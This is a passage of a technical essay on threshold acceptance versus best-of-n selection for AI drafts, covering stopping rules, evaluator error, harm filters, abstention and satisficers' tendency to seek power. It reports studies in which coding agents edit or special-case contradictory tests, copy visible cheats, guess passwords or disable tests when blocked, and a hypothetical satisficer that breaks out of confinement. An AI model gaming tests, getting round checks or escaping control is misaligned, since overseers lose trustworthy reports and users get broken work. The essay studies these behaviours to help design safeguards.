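The best-known theory of when to stop searching does not account for evaluator error. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) studied a searcher who pays a fee to learn the reward each of several sources holds, a problem now called Pandora's box. He proved that the best strategy uses a reservation price, a value at which the searcher stops looking. For a single proposer whose drafts cost c each, this is the stopping level τ from the first section, where the expected gain from one more draft equals c.

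If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, a new draft scores above τ with probability 1 − τ, and by (1 − τ)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is therefore (1 − τ)²/2, and setting this equal to c, the penalty for each new draft, gives the threshold. A penalty of 0.005 gives τ = 0.90, and a penalty of 0.00005 gives τ = 0.99.

At a threshold of 0.90, the searcher needs ten drafts on average and ends up with an average score of 0.95. Subtracting 0.05 for the drafts leaves 0.90, the same as the threshold. This equality holds for any distribution of scores. The rule is optimal because the reservation price is what the searcher can expect from carrying on, so the searcher does better to accept any higher score and refuse any lower one.

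The table shows what happens if a developer gets the threshold wrong when each draft costs 0.005.

| Threshold | Drafts on average | Average score | Average score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.925 | 0.892 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

Setting the threshold 0.05 too high does as much harm as setting it 0.10 too low. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, found a similar asymmetry. In their model, an agent with a fixed amount of time tries strategies at random and keeps the first one that satisfies it. The best threshold is always above the average reward but finite. With 100 periods and normally distributed rewards, it is 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Because aiming too high does more harm than aiming too low, they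 conclude that someone unsure about the distribution should aim lower. They also simulated agents who judged what was possible only from peers doing better than themselves. Those agents were never satisfied if they aimed above the average of that group. A developer who calibrates a threshold on a few impressive demonstrations could likewise set it too high.

The rule does not make the search safe, because it maximizes the score minus the cost of drafting, so the threshold rises as that cost falls. With uniform scores, cutting the cost a hundredfold raises the largest density ratio from 10 to 100, and the worst-case chance of the one-in-10,000 catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. With exponentially distributed scores, which have a longer upper tail, the same cut raises the ratio a hundredfold.

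Evaluator errors make this worse by spreading the scores out, which makes another draft look more valuable than it is and prolongs the search. When only half of any gain in score is real, as with the equal bell curves in the earlier sections, a developer who wants to maximize true value minus cost should set the threshold as if each draft cost twice as much. This corrects for ordinary error, but not for a rare draft that the evaluator badly overrates.

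### Stopping when the distribution is unknown

A developer rarely knows the distribution of scores for a request in advance, so the system has to learn it while drafting. The method of Kalayci and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of drafts and score them.
2. Fit a curve to the upper half of the scores (after exponentiating them), and use it to estimate the 99th percentile and the likely gain from another draft.
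3. Calculate the reservation price, erring on the high side because the sample is small.
4. Stop if the best draft so far reaches that price. Otherwise draw another and repeat.

In experiments by Kalayci and colleagues with four language models, two evaluators and 200 requests, the adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer drafts than best-of-n to reach the same quality. The reduction was largest for the strictest quality targets. When both methods used the same average number of drafts, the adaptive method got the higher score more than 54% of the time at most cost settings.

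Unlike Weitzman's rule, their version treats every draft above the 99th percentile as equally good, so any draft that reaches it ends the search. If the system estimates that percentile correctly, p can't fall below 1%, however few resources drafting takes.

In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that each request's scores follow a bell curve with an unknown average and spread. Their system writes three drafts, estimates both quantities, and updates the estimates after each new draft. It stops when the expected gain from continuing falls below the cost of another draft. The table compares it with best-of-32, using one of their two evaluators. The math figures are accuracy on competition problems, and the instruction figures are the share of responses that beat GPT-4's.

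| Model and task | First draft | Best-of-32 | *BEACON* | Drafts used by *BEACON* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, math | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini, math | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, instructions | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini, instructions | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

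The system used 51–88% fewer drafts and lost between 0.6 and 2.5 points. That is a good tradeoff if the scores are reliable, which Wan and colleagues say their guarantees assume. A draft that scores far above the others ends the search almost at once, which is a mistake if the evaluator has overrated it. The system also stops early when all the drafts score equally badly. For difficult tasks with variable scores, Wan and colleagues recommend a lower cost setting, which means choosing from more drafts on the requests where the evaluator may be least reliable.

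### How high to go when the errors are independent

If the evaluator makes mistakes, a threshold can be too high even when extra drafts take no time or compute. When its errors are independent of the drafts' true values and light-tailed, raising the threshold keeps increasing the average true value of accepted drafts. But if the errors' tails are sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, that average eventually falls back to the proposer's average. Kwa and colleagues proved both results for drafts that score above a threshold, and they note that this could describe a satisficing agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

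The heavy-tailed result describes only the limit as the threshold rises, and a moderate threshold can still help a lot. Suppose half of the drafts are worth 10 and half are worth 0, and the errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled up by two). Large errors then become rarer only in proportion to the square of their size.

| Threshold | Drafts that pass | Average true value |
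|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 |
| 0 | 74% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 9.4 |
| 10 | 26% | 9.6 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 0.10% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 5.5 |

A worthless draft needs an error of 100 to reach a threshold of 100, and a good one needs an error of 90. Under this curve, an error of 90 is only about 1.2 times as common as an error of 100, so the drafts that pass are a nearly even mix of good and worthless ones. With bell-curve errors of similar typical size, the smaller error would be far more common, and the average true value of the passing drafts would be 9.8 at a threshold of 5 and 10.0 at thresholds of 10 and above.

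*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes this as a question of whether selection can raise the score more easily through true value or through error. With bell curves, extreme values of either are very rare, so high scores usually come from a moderately high amount of both. With heavy-tailed errors, a high score is most likely to come from a single enormous error. In the example, the best threshold passes between a quarter and a half of all drafts, which is much looser than any cost calculation would suggest when drafts are cheap.

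The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be in the light-tailed case, although one result was ambiguous. The tests used 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, though sampling gives little information about scores too rare to appear in the sample.

### When the errors depend on the true value

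These theorems assume that errors are independent of true value, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They think dependence between the two explains why real reward models produce declines like the one in the 2022 experiments even though their scores look light-tailed.

Even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, a higher threshold can select worse drafts, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. True values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is exactly right about any draft worth more than 1 or less than −1, and its errors on the ordinary drafts in between follow a bell curve with variance 4. High thresholds then select ordinary drafts with lucky errors, because these are much more common than drafts that deserve such a high score. The average true value of a draft that passes is 0.74 at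 a threshold of 1 but only 0.32 at a threshold of 4. If the evaluator made the same errors about every draft, the average at 4 would be 0.98. Being accurate about the best drafts lowers the average because lucky errors no longer help those drafts pass.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit in this example as 0, which seems to be a mistake. At very high thresholds, the ordinary drafts that need the least luck to pass are those worth nearly 1, so the average should approach 1. This doesn't change the point of the example, because the average stays bounded as the threshold rises.

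Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, the true value and the error are both bell curves that may be correlated. For a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive and that a higher threshold helps. They therefore conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect in the light-tailed case. But the assumption matters a lot. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each step up in the threshold makes the accepted drafts worse, without any heavy tails.

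They also prove that as the threshold rises, the average true value of the drafts that pass increases, but the correlation between their scores and true values shrinks towards zero. At a high threshold, a draft's score is weak evidence of whether it is better than the others that passed, so picking one of them at random loses little.

Their other case combines an exponentially distributed true value, averaging 1, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. As the threshold m rises, the average true value falls towards 0, the lowest possible value, rather than just returning to 1. For high m, the average is roughly 1/m^(s−1), where the smallest error is 1 and s is larger when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, this gives 0.01 for s = 3 and 0.001 for s = 4, so the lighter tail gives a lower average true value. Checking only whether the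 tail is heavy could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

A developer therefore can't determine the right threshold from the scores. The theorem about corrupt states, in the section on the case for a good-enough action, gives a best threshold, δ, but computing it requires a limit on how many states are corrupt. In practice, the developer has to check true values at several thresholds and stop raising the threshold when those values stop improving.

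### Filtering for harm and ranking for usefulness

Many developers want a system that is as useful as possible without being harmful, so it seems natural to set a threshold for harm and take the top score for usefulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* recommends this combination and calls its version SITAlign. Its harmlessness scores run from −36 to 0. The threshold of −12 comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses at or above that score to be harmless. The paper says choosing a threshold isn't particularly hard in practice, because developers can use GPT-4's judgments or human feedback.

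That is too optimistic. The test used the same number of responses from each of six equal score ranges, so the 90% may not hold for the mix of responses that a deployed system produces. SITAlign's constraint also applies to the expected score, not to each response. A system that scores −5 nine times out of ten and −36 the tenth time averages about −8, which satisfies a threshold of −12.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also limit average harm, but they do it with a penalty. Each response gets a usefulness score r and a harm score c, and best-of-n takes the response with the highest r − λc. The developer sets a limit on average harm, and the method uses a small set of sample requests to find the λ that meets it. In their tests on two small language models, average harm exceeded the limit when λ was lower, and a higher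 λ reduced usefulness unnecessarily.

With no penalty (λ = 0), the models that Chittepu and colleagues used as judges rated best-of-n responses as highly harmful. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored responses similarly at λ = 0, the calibrated value and a much higher one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini rating usefulness and harmlessness as if they were one quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. This explanation is plausible, but the disagreement also shows how much the apparent benefit of a harm limit depends on which judge measures the harm.

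Unlike a threshold, a penalty on harm allows a more harmful response to be chosen over a less harmful one if it is useful enough. With λ = 0.6, the calibrated value for one of the models, a response with ten extra points of harm is chosen if it has more than six extra points of usefulness. For an assistant that can delete appointments, a hard limit on the harm of each action seems more appropriate.

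Even with a hard limit, ranking the survivors by usefulness can put pressure back on the harm filter, as the robot experiments suggested. Suppose 1% of the drafts that pass the filter are harmful. If the system picks one at random, it does harm 1% of the time. If it ranks ten survivors by usefulness, the result depends on how usefulness and undetected harm are related:

- If they are unrelated, the chance of harm stays at 1%.
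- If harmful drafts always look less useful, the chance falls almost to zero.
- If harmful drafts always look more useful, the chance rises to 9.6%, and with 50 survivors it would be 39%.

The last case is plausible. Draft 5 in the calendar example looked useful because it did something harmful, and a shortcut that ignores other people's interests will often look more useful than a plan that respects them.

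The developer can limit this pressure by ranking fewer drafts. Taking the most useful of the first k drafts that pass the filter makes harm at most k times as likely as picking at random from those that pass, so ranking three gives at most 3% in the example. A second threshold that keeps only the most useful third of the passing drafts has the same limit. Without such a cap, generating more drafts weakens the filter.

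### Setting and rechecking a threshold

The following procedure combines these results. It assumes that the developer can get trusted judgments of the true value of a limited number of drafts.

1. Collect drafts the proposer writes for a realistic mixture of requests, including hard ones, without selecting among them. Have people or a trusted model label which drafts are acceptable and which would do serious harm.
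2. Decide how often serious harm is tolerable, and divide that by the base rate. If one request in 1,000 is tolerable and the labels support a base rate of at most one in 10,000, the largest density ratio must not exceed 10, and p must not fall below 10%.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the average true value of the drafts that pass, the share of them that are unacceptable, and p for each kind of request. Discard any threshold that breaks the limit on p or passes too many unacceptable drafts.
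4. Choose the best remaining threshold on one half of the data and test it on the other half, since the winner of any comparison tends to look better than it is.
5. Cap the number of draws per request, which limits how much likelier any action can become even if the developer has misjudged p. When the draws run out, go to the fallback and leave the threshold where it is.

*GainCtrl* (2026) uses a similar replay to decide when an AI agent should abandon an attempt. It tries each threshold on complete recorded runs, with limits of 1 to 15 attempts, and discards any threshold that lowers quality by more than a set amount at any of those limits. If no threshold qualifies, it lets every attempt run to the end. Acceptance thresholds can be tested the same way on saved drafts, with little extra work.

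The threshold needs rechecking whenever the developer changes the proposer, its instructions or the evaluator, and when users start making different requests. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their calibration may be sensitive to such changes. They suggest repeating the calibration on resampled requests and using one of the more cautious results, though they haven't analyzed how well this works.

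Between full checks, the developer can monitor the acceptance rate for each kind of request. A fall means that the rule is selecting more strongly than planned. A rise could mean that the proposer has improved or that it has started writing drafts that exploit the evaluator, and the developer can only tell which by collecting fresh trusted labels. Some of those labels should go to a random sample of accepted drafts, and some to the highest-scoring ones, where the evaluator's worst errors are likely to be.

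## What to do when no candidate is good enough

A threshold is useful only if some drafts are good enough to pass it. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to find an hour next week when all six people are free, and no such hour exists. Best-of-n always returns the least bad draft, so it books something anyway, perhaps at 6 a.m. on Sunday. Threshold acceptance rejects such a draft, but without a stopping rule it keeps running until the evaluator misses a draft's flaw, such as a booking that works only because the assistant first deletes someone's appointment.

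### How often an accepted action is good

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones, and write g for the share of drafts that are good. The share of accepted drafts that are good is then

0.9g / (0.9g + 0.01(1 − g)).

| Good drafts (g) | Accepted drafts that are good | Average drafts until one passes | Chance that one passes within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 4 | nearly 100% |
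| 10% | 91% | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 48% | 53 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 92 | 67% |
| None | 0% | 100 | 63% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row, and only the base rate, the share of drafts that are good, changes. When good drafts are rare, the bad drafts that the evaluator accepts outnumber them. If a task is impossible and the evaluator judges each draft correctly 99% of the time, there is still a 63% chance that it accepts at least one bad draft in 100 tries.

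With the same evaluator, best-of-100 does worse than a threshold rule that gives up after 100 tries. If the only scores are pass and fail, and best-of-100 breaks ties at random, it takes a passing draft when there is one and a failing draft otherwise. When one draft in 1,000 is good, about 5.5% of its actions are good, compared with 8% for the threshold rule. On an impossible task, it takes a bad action every time. The threshold rule does better only because it can give up. Without a cap on tries, it would also take a bad action every time on an impossible task.

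Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula. If a is the chance that a draft is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then N tries end in a good action with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Extra tries raise the chance of ending up with a good draft towards a/s, the share of accepted drafts that are good, but never past it. In the row with one good draft in 1,000, that limit is 8%.

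The same arithmetic supports the commenter who doubted Stuart Armstrong's claim that bad options would be rare among those that pass an inspection. Armstrong assumed that acceptable futures are vastly more common than siren worlds, which are bad futures that pass inspection. If acceptable futures were rarer than siren worlds, the first future to pass would probably be a siren world.

### Why late acceptances are worse

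A developer usually doesn't know which requests are hard, but more rejections suggest a harder request. Suppose the evaluator is the one above, half of all requests are ordinary, with 30% good drafts, and the other half are impossible. An action accepted on the first try is good 94% of the time. That falls to 61% on the tenth try and 6% on the twentieth, because by then the system has finished nearly all the ordinary requests.

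Real tasks split roughly like this. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how a cap on the number of tries affects scores on programming tasks. They had each model write 200 programs per task, accepted the first program that passed a basic set of tests, and used a much fuller set to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, a faulty program that passed the basic tests lost a set number of points, and giving up earned 0. When the penalty for a faulty program was 4 points, the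 best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best cap was zero. They assumed that the tries themselves were free.

The results are similar for the invented mixture of ordinary and impossible requests. The best cap is 11 tries if a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, and 6 if it does four times as much harm.

Iyengar's formula, by contrast, never falls as the number of tries grows, because it counts a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. The same assumption affects how to judge one of the paper's experiments, in which software agents had a single attempt at each of 492 real programming issues. Adding a threshold lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, since the evaluator rejected some correct patches and the agents had no second attempt. But without the threshold, the system submitted a failed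 patch about two times in three, and a developer who has to deal with those patches might well prefer the threshold.

A cap that suits one proposer may not suit the model that replaces it. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of faulty programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted from weaker models were more often wrong. Both can be true because a stronger model writes fewer faulty programs, but those it does write are more likely to pass the tests.

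### Letting people reject every option

Most reward models learn from people who choose the better of two answers. The resulting scores can rank answers but can't say whether any of them is acceptable. Rho and Lee add a third choice, rejecting everything. In their model, each answer i has a score R, and a labeler picks it with probability

e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j)),

where the sum runs over all the answers on offer. The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting them all, which has a score of 0. An answer that scores 0 is therefore one that a labeler, offered nothing else, would accept half the time. At a score of 2 the labeler would accept it 88% of the time. People can be stricter about factual questions than about poems, and zero still means "barely acceptable" for both.

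Choices that reject every candidate must stay in the training data in their natural proportion. Rho and Lee mention an earlier dataset in which labelers could mark both answers as invalid, but its creators dropped those cases. Rebalancing the data also moves the zero point. If a developer discards half of the rejections, every score rises by log 2, or 0.69, and an answer that people would accept only one time in three appears borderline.

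The zero point alone does not prevent false acceptances. In the experiment described earlier, a fixed threshold of zero let through about as many unacceptable drafts as best-of-32 did, while a threshold that rose with the number of drafts reduced that number by 70%.

The rising threshold comes from a simple calculation:

1. Find hard requests by generating 150 drafts for each of 500 requests and keeping those where the evaluator almost never gives a score above zero.
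2. Pool the scores from the hard requests, and find the share F that fall below zero.
3. For N drafts, choose the threshold τ so that all N drafts score below it with probability F.

If 98% of drafts for hard requests score below zero, a single draft has a 2% chance of passing. With 32 drafts, the threshold rises to about the 99.94th percentile, which keeps the chance that any of them passes at 2%, though it can be up to 4% because the system checks after 16 drafts and again after 32. Extra drafts therefore add hardly any false acceptances on hard requests. But easy requests face the same strict threshold, which is why the method rejected so many acceptable drafts.

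Rho and Lee simulated human choices in their test by adding random noise to the sentiment classifier's scores, without using human participants. The noise was so large that even a perfectly positive continuation would have beaten rejection only 73% of the time.

### Asking several checkers

Running the evaluator several times can also reduce false acceptances by making its judgments more accurate. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) describe a version called repeated checking with regeneration. A language model writes a response, and n copies of a checker model each vote on it separately. If at least k approve, the system sends the response. Otherwise it discards the response and writes a new one.

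This approach was tested on two narrow tasks. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the other, an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot and succeeded 22% of the time. With six checkers, the failure rates fell to 15.6% and 3.2%.

On the math task, a single checker approved 72.9% of right answers and 20.6% of wrong ones. The table applies the paper's formula to those rates and shows compute as a multiple of what it takes to write one response without checking it.

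| Approvals needed | Accepted answers that are wrong | Cost per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 62% | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 32% | 3.2 |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.6% | 15 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.08% | 48 |

According to the paper, the experiments required four approvals out of six. But its predicted failure rates, 15.5% and 2.2%, and the share of math answers that passed fit the formula only if three approvals were enough. The lower rows of the table are therefore untested calculations.

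A cap on tries also works better with several checkers. If five of six must approve and the system stops after ten responses, it finds an acceptable answer to the math problem 87% of the time. If every response were wrong, the chance of it accepting any of them would be less than 2%.

These figures assume that each new response is an independent draw, that the checkers vote independently on each response, and that all wrong answers are equally convincing. The last assumption is the weakest, and Watts and Sokol relax it in a second formula that gives each sampled response its own approval rate. They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers grows, provided the response most likely to win approval is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is huge.

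Suppose one response in 1,000 to the math problem is wrong but persuades each checker 95% of the time. When six checkers must all approve, about 1.3% of accepted answers are errors of this kind. With 20 checkers the share rises to 34%, because the convincing error wins unanimous approval far more often than a right answer does. The paper estimates that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as no checking on one task and 160 times as much on the other. Those estimates come from samples of 100 and 50 responses, which would usually not include a convincing error this rare.

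Convincing errors are common. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine votes instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 5% and for right answers by only 3%, so the extra votes did not help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised it for right answers by 7%. More votes raise the highest achievable accuracy only when they increase the acceptance rate for right answers by a larger factor than for wrong ones, which a developer can check on a small labeled sample.

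### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

The calculations so far assume that false acceptances happen by chance. A capable agent that can see the tests may also write something designed to pass them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer is 2. Agents were instructed to stop and report a flawed test. No program that followed the specification could pass, so every pass was a false acceptance.

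GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks built from real software projects when the tests contradicted each other, and 76% when researchers had changed one expected value. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer, or that redefined what "equal" meant.

When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%, while the success rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered performance on solvable tasks.

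Newer models still do this. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, while two Claude models never did. The three models that cheated recognized the conflict in their written reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. The instructions had said that a task is accepted when all tests pass. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification overrides a contradictory test, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 episodes. Some of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions about what counted as success. A developer can easily add such a sentence for a known conflict, but not for one nobody has noticed.

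### When later drafts depend on earlier ones

The formulas for threshold acceptance assume that each draft is an independent draw from the same proposer. Many agents instead write each new draft with their rejected attempts still in context. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much an earlier attempt can affect later ones, using programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* and agents that could read a record of their teammates' work.

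Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In another experiment, a reviewer model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. By comparison, 7% of agents working alone in Vaid's first experiment cheated. Vaid suggests that a visible cheat partly gives agents permission and partly shows them working code that gets past the faulty test.

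Vaid mostly studied teams, but the effect isn't limited to them. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's. Seeing only honest failures also led some agents to cheat, with 14% doing so after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

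Under a threshold rule, the base rate of bad drafts can rise during the search. If a rejected cheat stays in the proposer's context, the next draft may be more likely to be a cheat, and each cheat is another chance for the evaluator to accept one by mistake. The harm bound from the section on selection strength then no longer holds, because it uses the base rate of a fresh draft.

The obvious remedy is to start every draft from a clean context. One of Vaid's experiments partly supports this. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops others from copying it. Clean contexts also deprive agents of the feedback that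 helped them solve three more tasks in a hundred in *ImpossibleBench*.

The effect varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### When to give up, and whom to tell

The simplest protection is to cap the number of tries. If the evaluator passes 1% of bad drafts, the chance of accepting a bad draft on an impossible task is about 5% with a cap of five tries and about 10% with a cap of ten. The ordinary requests in the earlier example, where 30% of drafts are good, pass within five tries 80% of the time and within ten tries 96% of the time.

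When the tries run out, the system can abstain. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, shows that if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below one half. If a wrong action loses c times what a right one gains, the break-even chance is c/(1 + c), or 80% when c is 4. With the evaluator from the first table, an accepted draft has less than an 80% chance of being right unless at least 4.3% of the proposer's drafts are good.

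Doing nothing can also be harmful, and asking a person is often better. But agents don't reliably ask. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke something in the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In the cases that needed outside help, agents found enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, usually within about eight steps, but a third of those runs continued to the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests.

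Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests made after the evidence was clear fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also led to a few handoffs on tasks that would have recovered by themselves. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, and a rule-based monitor outside the agent worked better for it. A developer using a threshold rule can have the loop enforce the handoff instead of relying on the model to choose it.

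People are also imperfect evaluators, especially when a system consults them often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue among users of its coding agent. By default, they had to approve each command, and over time they stopped paying close attention. A person who approves everything has a false-acceptance rate of 100%. It therefore makes sense for a system to ask rarely and to explain what went wrong when it does. Chen and colleagues found that agents' requests for help nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and checked.

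The system should also record its rejections, including those that came before an acceptance. A draft that passes after 19 failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once, and a developer could send only the late acceptances to a person for review. Rho and Lee suggest using the rejection rate to judge the proposer. If people keep rejecting every option, the developer should improve the proposer rather than lower the standard.

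The acceptance rate can also show when most of the drafts the evaluator accepts are bad. If the evaluator passes 90% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones, and 1.5% of all drafts for some kind of request pass, then only about 0.6% of the drafts are good, and two thirds of the accepted ones are bad. Telling 1.5% apart from the 1% that would pass if every draft were bad takes well over a thousand drafts, so the developer would have to pool data from many similar requests.

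## How acceptable actions can still be dangerous

Earlier sections covered evaluators that misjudge drafts, sometimes because a draft fools them. An evaluator that makes no mistakes can still accept a dangerous draft, because its score covers only what the designer chose to measure.

Suppose a shared drive is full and a user asks an assistant to free at least 5 GB. The evaluator calculates exactly how much space each plan would free. Deleting any one of 200 folders would meet the target, because each is larger than 5 GB. Eight of them hold cached files and old installers that nobody needs, and the other 192 hold people's work.

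An assistant that maximized free space would wipe the drive. One that settles for freeing 5 GB has no reason to do that, but it also has no reason to delete the old installers rather than a colleague's project. If it picks at random, with equal probability, among the folders larger than 5 GB, it destroys someone's work 96% of the time. Lowering the target to 1 GB barely helps. If 600 folders are larger than 1 GB and 30 of those are disposable, it still destroys someone's work 95% of the time. Raising the target to 50 GB can be worse, since every folder above that size may hold someone's work.

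### What "good enough" leaves open

Stuart Armstrong, who described siren worlds, pointed out in 2015 that the definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to do the least it can to reach its goal, though people picture it that way. He imagined an agent that values paperclips and is satisfied with an expected utility of 0.5, which it can reach by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could also break out of its confines, send a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write an enormous work of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or rebuild itself as a maximizer, which the next section covers. All of these plans are acceptable to it. Armstrong concluded that a designer who wants minimal impact has to build it in deliberately.

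A commenter asked why the agent would do any of these other things if it gained nothing by them. That question applies to an agent that needs a reason for each extra step, but a satisficer, as defined, only needs the whole plan to reach the target. Another commenter observed that when several moves are good enough, a satisficer's choice depends more on quirks of its own thinking than on the problem. Under threshold acceptance, those quirks come from the proposer.

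### Turner's three fruits

Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that satisficers have a worse problem than unpredictability. Many outcomes are open only to an agent that has first gained some power, meaning the ability to bring about many different things. An agent that stays switched on has more power than one that people have shut down, and an agent with money usually has more than one without. A satisficer that is equally likely to pick any acceptable outcome will therefore tend to pick one that requires power.

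His satisficer chooses among outcome lotteries. A lottery is a set of probabilities over outcomes, such as a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of an apple. The agent can bring about a finite set of lotteries, C, and it has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It discards every lottery whose expected utility is below a threshold t and picks uniformly at random from the rest. The chance that its pick belongs to some smaller set X is therefore

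(number of lotteries in X with expected utility of at least t) / (number of lotteries in C with expected utility of at least t),

or 0 if nothing qualifies.

In Turner's example, a robot called Frank chooses among a cherry, an apple and a banana. Suppose the three fruits have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how many of the six possible assignments make Frank more likely to take the apple or banana than the cherry.

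| Threshold | Fruits that qualify | Apple or banana likelier | Cherry likelier | Tie | Average chance of apple or banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |

With a threshold of 7, only the best fruit qualifies, so Frank is a maximizer. With a threshold of 3, two fruits qualify. Frank then never takes the cherry if it is worth 0, and takes it half the time if it is worth 5 or 10.

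The last column doesn't change with the threshold. Each fruit gets each utility equally often across the six assignments, so Frank takes each fruit a third of the time at every threshold. If one outcome were available without power and 99 others only with it, the average chance of seeking power would be 99% at any threshold that at least one outcome meets.

### Why satisficing doesn't remove the tendency

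Turner traces this result to a property he calls retargetability. A rule is retargetable if changing one setting redirects it to a different outcome. People can redirect a robot that carries a vase by changing the destination in its memory, but a ball rolling into a valley will still end up at the bottom after a small change. For Frank, that setting is the utility function.

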